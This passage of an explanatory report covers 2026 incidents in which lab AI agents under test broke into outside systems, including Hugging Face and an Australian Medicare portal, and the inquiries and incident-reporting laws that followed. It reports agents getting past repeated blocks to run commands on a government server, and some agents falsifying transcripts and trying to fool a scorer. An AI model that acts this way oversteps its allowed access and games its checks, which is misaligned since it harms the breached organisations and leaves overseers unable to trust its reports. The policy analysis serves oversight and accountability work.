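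The figure of 80 is still fairly credible as a minimum, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate it to a law enforcement office. The figure of 27 is weaker because it depends on how the state groups related events, such as thousands of posts on one wiki, and OpenAI might count them differently.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) both quote the reply, and neither quotes anyone disputing the two numbers. OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since nobody has published a comparable count for Anthropic, Google or Meta. Without one, OpenAI's count of 80 could mean that it was more careless than those labs, ran more tests, or searched its logs more thoroughly.

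Boone also quotes Bonta's claim that the "true extent" of OpenAI's violations is still unknown because the company has not been transparent. As a prosecutor in a lawsuit, Bonta has an interest in saying so. But if he is right, even an investigation with subpoena power has not established the full extent of the violations in two months.

No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand more documents and question employees under oath, including those on call on June 27. Evidence filed in court is usually public, though OpenAI could ask the judge to seal some of it. A settlement could also end the case before anybody testifies.

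### What the new Congress could change

The members elected in November take office on January 3, 2027. The majority party in each chamber sets the committees' agendas and controls most subpoenas, so Democrats who could only write letters in 2026 would have much more power to investigate in any chamber their party controls. Hawley would lose his chair and control of his inquiry if Democrats controlled the Senate.

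Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, has announced that one of the Senate Homeland Security committee's first hearings in the new Congress will cover the risk AI poses to security and critical infrastructure. *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that she was responding to a study by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress. The office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and within 12 hours all four produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack.

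That study suggests that investigators can also get facts about a lab by testing its products without asking permission. OpenAI objected that the office had used an older version of ChatGPT, but it could not prevent the test. This works only for models that anybody can use, so investigators can't secretly test a prototype that OpenAI keeps in encrypted storage.

Hassan's hearing would also concern people who misuse AI, whereas no one directed the Hugging Face attack. The new Congress could therefore take a great interest in AI security without learning what happened at OpenAI in June.

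### Questions in the British Parliament

British select committees, the groups of MPs that scrutinise the government, can formally summon people and documents. They have little power to punish anyone who refuses and cannot make a witness travel from abroad. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee investigating disinformation, and suffered no penalty. But when the head of a small company that was suing Facebook visited London, the committee used its powers to make him hand over internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed, and then published them.

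The committees that took up AI in autumn 2026 have so far used gentler methods. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the Hugging Face incident meant for British AI safety policy, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, what the government had discussed with the labs, and whether it still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She asked for answers by September 18 and intended to publish them.

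These were good questions about policy, but the minister who received them did not have OpenAI's records, so even a complete reply would have told the public about the British government's views but little about the incident. The rest of her letter concerned Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency.

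On October 13, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned the companies. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who described leaving over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from senior officials and AISI, the government's AI testing body.

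Hearing former employees before company witnesses was a good idea, because a company witness finds it harder to give a general assurance about safety just after former colleagues have contradicted it. Former employees are also well placed to describe, from experience, how a lab treats people who raise concerns. Those who testified described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to stay quiet.

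There is earlier evidence for the last two. In 2024, Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares in the company as a result. After the press reported on such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Former employees' evidence is weaker on how common a problem is, because a committee is unlikely to hear from the many people who stayed and were content.

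The company witnesses quoted in the press worked on policy and public affairs. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs that GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had decided not to release, "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that decision two weeks earlier. Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said the company thought the models it had released were safe. His statement didn't cover the unreleased model that had broken into a company's application during one of Anthropic's tests.

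Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained afterwards of "disarray among the tech giants" over rules. He also said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act, which partly answers Onwurah's question about voluntary commitments.

### The British committee's report

The committee's *Guardrails for Growth*, published on November 18, identifies ten weaknesses in British safeguards and calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law summarises the report in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

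The committee's central finding is that the current arrangements depend on the labs' consent. AISI has expert staff but no legal right to examine a model, so a lab can refuse to provide one or provide it too late for the results to affect a release. No general law requires labs to tell the British government about incidents or near misses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, had reached a similar conclusion about AISI in September, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

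The trade committee wants the law to require developers of high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". How much this would help depends on what "meaningful" includes. The transcripts OpenAI first selected for METR and Redwood left out most of the agents' activity, even though the access the two groups had sounds meaningful. I think a law on access should let evaluators search a lab's records, or at least draw random samples from them, rather than leave the selection to the lab.

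The committee also wants independent verification of developers' safety claims. The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each sets its own threshold for what is unsafe and judges its own models against it. A new regulator would have the power to require outside checks, pause high-risk training or testing, block a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

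The power to pause testing matters most for incidents like those of 2026, because several of the models involved were still in testing and one was never meant for release. Rules that applied only when a product went on sale would not have covered them. But a British regulator could not easily stop a lab from running a test on a computer in California, so its strongest threat would probably be to block the lab's products in Britain.

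The committee would keep the regulator separate from AISI. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable. Another argument for separation is that if AISI were the regulator, it would have to investigate itself when its tests went wrong, as they did in July.

The committee recommends mandatory incident reporting and lists the lack of a duty to report near misses among the ten weaknesses. It also wants protected channels and better legal protection for whistleblowers. A British law would be most useful to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and less useful to an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco, who is more likely to have seen what happened in June.

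The government normally has two months to respond to a committee's report, so its response is due by mid-January 2027. The closest it has come to responding so far was in November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other committees. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he wanted countries to agree that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and "swiftly report incidents", and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.

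Burnham and the committee therefore want similar things, but on different timetables. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes to secure the agreement at a summit in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027. The committee had argued that seeking an international agreement must not delay domestic safeguards. Until Parliament passes a law, Burnham can only offer labs AISI's help and ask them to be open, and the committee had just found that asking was not enough.

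### What became public because of the inquiries

The table lists the main candidates for facts that outsiders owe to the American and British inquiries.

| Fact | Where it came out | Did the public need the inquiry to learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing | California's complaint | Yes, as far as is known |
| OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of them | California's complaint | Partly; it is the state's tally, and only the comparison with 80 is new |
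| OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the July evaluation | Senate hearing | Probably not; METR could have published it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't refuse enough" | Commons committee | Partly; the press had already reported that OpenAI shelved it over safety |
| The British government had not decided how or when to act on AI safety | Commons committee | Yes, but it concerns the government, not a lab |

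Only the first is a substantial new fact about what happened inside a lab. None of the inquiries has publicly established who approved the restart on July 7 or why staff let the earlier run continue.

One reason is that most of the inquiries could not force anybody to answer, and OpenAI had already chosen not to address the most important questions. The investigators who do have legal powers usually work in private. The FTC may have many useful documents that the public has not seen, and California's evidence became public only because Bonta filed a lawsuit.

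Timing also mattered, because Hawley started from OpenAI's own report two weeks after it came out, and any new investigator needs time to learn more than the company has already said. The British committees were mostly asking what the law should be, so they had less need to reconstruct what happened in June.

The inquiries may also have prompted labs to disclose more on their own, because a lab that expects awkward questions may decide to publish first. OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on American government websites on September 25, the day after Blumenthal's deadline and six days before Hawley's. The senators' letters may have sped up this disclosure, but they may also have made no difference, since OpenAI was already reviewing its logs and Transluce published its own findings about government sites the same day.

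## What did Australia learn from the Medicare portal breach?

The June 2026 breach of a Medicare statistics portal is the best-documented case of a lab telling a victim about a break-in. The public record includes OpenAI's email to the agency that runs the portal, an OpenAI executive's testimony to a parliamentary committee, and almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the breach, and Australian officials then delayed in informing one another.

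### How the news travelled

Most of the chronology comes from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, that draws on those messages. Dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Other accounts often use US dates, which put the breach on June 18 and the announcement on September 23, each a day earlier.

OpenAI's research team had asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of a released model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026),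 the agent hit repeated blocks before finding a way around them.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
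| September 14 | They begin testing whether the reported flaw is real | 87 |
| September 15 | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
| About September 18 | Services Australia tells its minister, Katy Gallagher | 91 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
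| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach from New York | 97 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. It didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and found it while searching its records after the attack on Hugging Face. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach, so Australia learned of it partly because Hugging Face's staff had detected the attack on their own company.

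The next 29 days are harder to excuse. In that time OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident and answered the House Democrats' questions about earlier failures. A footnote in that answer mentioned unspecified activities in May and June, which may well have included the Medicare breach. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also met Sam Altman in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Nothing public shows whether Altman knew about the breach by then. Either he knew and had an easy opportunity to mention it, or about three weeks had passed without OpenAI's chief executive learning of a break-in at a foreign government's website.

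In the email, OpenAI described the flaw and what its agent had done with it, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it sent the email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which would have suited a stranger who had spotted a weakness in the website. OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and it could have called ASD or a minister's office. Albanese complained about the delay and how OpenAI gave notice. He said Altman had acknowledged "issues with protocols" at the company, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*.

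The government then took a further two weeks. *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that staff checked the inbox only once a day. A daily check should have found the email within 24 hours, but it took almost 36. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, but the agency did not begin testing the flaw until after the weekend. The AI Safety Institute, whose staff presumably know more about AI agents than anyone at Services Australia, did not hear until nine days after the email arrived.

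This was consistent with the agency's record. In 2024, a government audit found its arrangements for handling cybersecurity incidents only "partly effective", according to the Australian Computer Society's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). ANAO, the national audit office, later audited how the agency protects personal information. It again found the agency "partly effective" and listed transparency and reporting among the deficiencies.

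That later audit showed that the government, which complained about late notice, was often late in reporting breaches itself. Over seven years, Services Australia notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches, and it sent 117 of those notices (71%) 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach. The comparison is rough, because many of the agency's cases involved customers whom scammers had tricked into handing over their details, and staff had to assess each case before reporting it. The figures don't excuse OpenAI, but they suggest that late reporting is common in large organisations and that a legal duty alone doesn't fix it, since Services Australia was already under one.

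### What the agent reached

According to OpenAI's email, the model had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. Security specialists call this remote code execution and consider it one of the more serious flaws, because an intruder who can run commands can often do much more than read files. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in.

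Albanese's account mostly agrees. He said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, that nobody believed it had reached personal information, and that there was no sign of a wider break-in to Services Australia's network. He also said the agency had found that the agent wrote "files", not just one file, to the server, and was looking into this. A single test file is harmless, but a file that kept running after the agent left would not be. ASD helped with a forensic investigation that could show whether any file did so, but the government has not published the results.

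Marles and Albanese both called the impact minor, and it seems to have been, largely because the portal contained statistics about things like health spending. But the agent had pushed past repeated refusals and got control of part of a government server. The same behaviour could have done much more harm on a server that held patients' records.

Anyone else who found the flaw could also have exploited it, from at least June 19 until Services Australia began fixing it in mid-September. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, has said that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it has fallen to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report. If he is roughly right, a lab that waits a month to report a flaw puts the victim at risk from people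 with worse intentions than its agent had. Gallagher has since asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's newer data site because the portal was an old system.

### How many government websites?

Published counts range from three to at least five. The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) called three government systems besides the Medicare portal "potentially compromised". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* identified the three as sites of Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and the Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles said that the agent's visits to them appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

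OpenAI named the same three bodies and Services Australia when it apologised on September 29, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). A week later, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed access to data in at least five federal and state websites. These numbers can all be right, because one public body can run several websites, or the fifth site might belong to a body OpenAI has not named. In November, the report on Head Topics gave a total of three.

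The Medicare portal is the only site with a confirmed break-in to non-public files. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent tried to get non-public data and failed. Marles's description, "entirely normal", was therefore too generous for that site, although he was probably right that the agent obtained only public information there. The public has no detailed account of what happened at the other three or more sites, so press reports that OpenAI's agents "breached several" government websites go beyond the evidence.

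### OpenAI before the committee

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI in Sydney on October 6. Altman declined to appear, and the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, from the United States. Kwon was still a more useful witness than most who appeared elsewhere. Hawley's subcommittee in Washington had heard from nobody at OpenAI six days earlier, and the British committee heard from policy staff a week later.

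Kwon began with an apology. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, quotes him as saying, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He told the committee that OpenAI should have informed the affected organisations much sooner, and that it had waited to understand more of the facts. He said the company had learned that it is better to tell people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

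His reason for waiting is common and has some merit. A company that warns people before checking its facts will sometimes raise a false alarm, and by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. But in this case Services Australia was better placed than OpenAI to find out whether the flaw was real. Its staff began testing on a Monday and had their answer on Tuesday. A mistaken warning in August would have wasted perhaps two days of their time, while the delay left the server open for another month.

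OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and to send them regular updates. Kwon said the company was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and had found no other incidents involving Australian websites. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice was fair, since an agent had got into an old government system by a method he described as "not super-sophisticated", but it would have sounded better from someone outside OpenAI.

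Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none. He said Anthropic would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Its quick notices in July partly support him, although it had taken months to find the first of those break-ins. Three days after Orr's evidence, Anthropic disclosed further activity by its agents on websites elsewhere. This doesn't contradict what he said about Australia, but a lab can only report what its searches have found so far.

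Both companies told the committee that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such incidents. They also acknowledged that notifying anyone was at their own discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. That admission is more useful than their support, which might weaken once a draft law specified a deadline and a penalty, or required them to report near misses.

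### The rapid review

Albanese set up a taskforce on the day he announced the breach and released its 18 recommendations on November 10, less than seven weeks later. The Cyber Safety Review Board took almost eight months to complete its Microsoft review. But the Australian review was narrower. It mainly had to decide whether the government's own processes were fit to deal with cyber incidents caused by AI, so it was unlikely to explain what OpenAI's managers had been thinking in August.

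The prime minister's department led the taskforce, which also included ASD, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI (which oversees the design of national AI standards), the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Services Australia. The review therefore had plenty of expertise but little independence. Services Australia, which had missed the breach and then the email, was helping to decide whether the government's processes had worked.

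Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the review asked the government to consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but accepting this one commits it only to considering mandatory reporting. Albanese obscured this when he told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting".

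On the same day, however, the government announced separately that it would legislate for mandatory protections. The law firm Piper Alderman summarised the plan in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies that develop the most advanced models and want to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
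- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

None of these duties applied yet. The announcement included no draft bill, start date or thresholds for deciding which companies and models the law would cover. The government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027.

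The first duty would cover internal models, such as the one that got into the portal. How much the duty to notify would help depends on what "rapidly" comes to mean. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from when its security team documented the breach, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, which is 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the government could have done so.

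The announced duty is also a duty to tell the government. In the Medicare case the government was the victim, so one report could meet the duty and notify the victim. If an agent broke into a private hospital, the company would need to tell the hospital too. News reports on Head Topics suggest that companies would have to inform affected parties within a fixed time, but nobody has published a text that settles this.

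A new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people capable of testing these models and investigating serious incidents. The question is reasonable, since the government set up the institute with A$30 million and no legal powers. Australia does have some leverage over OpenAI, which is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney and presumably wants to keep operating in the country.

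The plan reversed government policy. The National AI Plan of December 2025 had dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws instead, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The breach probably hardened the government's position, but it wasn't the only reason for the change, because the Office of AI had begun overseeing the design of national AI standards in July, two months before ministers heard about the breach.

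### A possible new crime

In September, Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences" for the breach, but none had followed by November. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to the report on Head Topics. The government, as the victim, could have reported one itself, so the lack of an investigation is weak evidence of whether OpenAI broke the law. According to the same Head Topics report, the agent broke no current law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) records that Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether this was why OpenAI had escaped charges.

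The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for future cases. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company meant the agent to break in. That requirement is the main obstacle to using ordinary hacking laws. Burke made a similar point, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials.

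It is unclear whether the offence would have covered the Medicare breach. A court would have to decide whether reading some program files counts as harmful conduct, and whether it was reasonable to give an agent internet access without the usual safeguards. The review also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and explore protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. These two measures could conflict, depending on how the government drafts them.

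### How open was the government?

The government published the review's recommendations but withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Journalists at his press conference had no chance to read the recommendations before questioning him, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

The table compares the ways in which information about the breach came out.

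| Channel (2026) | Who decided what to release | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's email, September 10 | OpenAI; Australia's ABC News later obtained the text | The flaw, and what the agent read and wrote |
| Albanese's announcement, September 24 | The government | That the breach had happened, and when and how OpenAI gave notice |
| Committee hearing, October 6 | OpenAI's witness, under questioning | Why OpenAI waited, and that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered |
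| Rapid review, November 10 | The government | Recommendations, without the findings behind them |
| Tabled emails and texts, November 23 | The government, after a senator's request | When OpenAI had documented the breach, and how officials handled the notice |

The public learned less about what had happened from the review than from any other channel, even though the review had the best access to the government's records. The tabled messages came out only because Senator Fatima Payman of Western Australia asked for them. They show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to. The staff may have had a sensible concern about alarming the public with incomplete facts, or they may have been concerned about who would look bad. Either way, the government was managing the timing of the news, although it wants labs to report quickly.

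In New York, Albanese explained the delay between his office learning of the breach and his announcement by saying, "This was about ascertaining the facts." Two weeks later, Kwon gave the committee much the same reason for OpenAI's delay. Albanese told the public five days after his office heard, while OpenAI took at least 29 days after its security team had documented the breach to tell the victim, who needed to know sooner than the public did. Still, that both gave this reason shows how natural an excuse it is, and a law that let organisations wait until they understood an incident would give them a lot of room to delay.

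The government has good reason to keep part of the review secret, since an account of how the agent got in might help someone attack other old government systems. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that when Albanese announced the breach, he said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The government could answer that question in general terms without helping attackers much, but it hasn't.

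Marles shared one conclusion from the unpublished report, saying it "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". The report may show that, but those protections missed an intruder running commands on a government server, and nobody outside the government can check what else the report contains about them. If a lab had quoted one flattering line from an investigation and withheld the rest, ministers would have been right to object.

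## What must labs report by law, and what do they only promise?

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of an incident. Elsewhere, the European Union has required labs to report certain incidents since August 2025 and California has since January 1, 2026. New York will do so from January 1, 2027. But the two American laws mostly concern deaths, injuries and billion-dollar damage, so few if any of the 2026 break-ins clearly required a report under them. The European rules come closer to requiring one, although lawyers disagree about how broadly they apply.

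### The three reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train "frontier models", meaning models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These companies must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
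- harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The last kind doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The agents of 2026 carried out unsupervised cyberattacks, but the harm was far below those thresholds.

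New York's RAISE Act copies California's four categories almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the lab decides that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a lab can't postpone the deadline by putting off the decision.

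Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

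The Act doesn't define "undue delay" for these models. A voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Labs that sign the Code can use it to show they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, so it must show compliance another way.

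| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
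| If death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public gets | Yearly anonymous totals from January 2027 | Yearly anonymous totals from January 2028 | No routine publication of incident reports |

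For a company with annual turnover of $10 billion, the European penalty of 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum. An earlier version of California's bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. In both states, the penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

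The Code also requires much more information than the state laws. California requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A signatory of the Code must explain the chain of events, identify the victim and eventually provide a root-cause analysis. The first report can be incomplete, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* advises labs to report what they know and record what is missing. The lab must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Investigators could learn a lot from such a report, but the AI Office has to treat it as confidential.

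None of these laws requires a lab to notify an organisation its agent has broken into. In July, officials in Brussels knew about Anthropic's break-ins before one of the victims did. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. Anthropic still hadn't reached one of its three victims when it published.

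### Two incidents, clause by clause

The table applies each definition to two events. In the first, an agent that a lab is testing internally gets into another company's servers, as at Hugging Face. In the second, an agent reads non-public files on a government website but takes no personal data, as in the Medicare case. The table uses plain readings of the texts, and a regulator or court could read them differently.

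| Clause | Agent under test enters another company's servers | Agent reads non-public government files |
|---|---|---|
| **California and New York** | | |
| Access to model weights causes death or injury | No | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, unless the damage is enormous | No |
| Loss of control causes death or injury | No | No |
| Model deceives its developer and shows increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Probably not |
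| **EU AI Act** | | |
| Death or serious harm to health | No | No |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No, for an ordinary company | No |
| Breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | Doubtful, and only if the agent took personal data | Probably not |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful | No |
| **EU Code of Practice** | | |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably yes | Doubtful |

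The $1 billion threshold is very high. Damage at Hugging Face, a $4.5 billion company, would have had to exceed a fifth of its value, and a fall in the value of its shares wouldn't count. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion would be almost pointless if a catastrophic risk "materialises" in any unsupervised cyberattack, even one that does little harm, though a lawyer could argue for that reading.

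Deception is the only one of the four American categories that doesn't require anyone to be harmed, so a break-in is most likely to qualify under it. Entering a stranger's server doesn't in itself deceive the developer, but falsifying transcripts and trying to fool a scorer, as some of the Hugging Face agents did, might count as deception. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply, because ExploitGym tested hacking.

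OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small and didn't fool its monitors, or that they showed no greater risk of a catastrophe. The lab makes this judgement first, in private. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed one.

The Medicare agent is an even weaker case for mandatory reporting under American law, because the blocks it got past belonged to the government website and not to OpenAI. Neither state's law would require a report unless the agent also misled OpenAI's monitors.

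In Europe, the main doubt is whether the Act's definition of a serious incident limits which cybersecurity breaches labs must report under the Code. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks, but the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A lab could therefore claim that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of the four outcomes in Article 3. That reading would make the Code's separate deadline for breaches almost redundant, so the AI Office probably expects labs to report serious breaches even without those outcomes.

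Guidance on the Act's other categories is thin. A draft from the European Commission (2025) explains "serious incident" for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but leaves the duty on general-purpose models to separate guidance. If regulators borrowed its approach, a breach of fundamental rights would count only if it were significant and large in scale. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also reports that the draft judges harm to property by factors such as its economic impact and permanence. A stolen password that the victim can replace within an hour would probably not qualify, but damage that takes weeks to repair might.

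It is also unclear whether the Code covers a breach of a government website outside Europe. Article 3 doesn't limit serious incidents to EU territory, but the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, and a breach in Canberra may have no such impact. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12 at the latest. If the Code covers that breach, the AI Office should have had a report within five days, by August 17. Services Australia heard about the breach on September 10.

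### Does it matter that a model is unreleased?

California's definition depends on computing power, so a model can qualify before it is released, or even if it never is. The law also expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use. The research prototype in the Hugging Face attack was never released, and OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it required. But the total includes the training of any earlier model it was built on, so the prototype probably qualifies.

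Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. According to the legislative analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the material that labs would have to publish.

New York's law applies only to models that somebody develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A product like ChatGPT meets this condition, but a prototype that a San Francisco team runs only on computers in Texas might not. The law would then not cover the kind of model that caused most of the trouble in July.

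The EU's exclusion is more explicit. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is doubtful whether an agent reaching the real world by accident counts as such testing. But the Code commits its signatories to managing risks during development, and it treats a version of a model with its safeguards removed as the same model.

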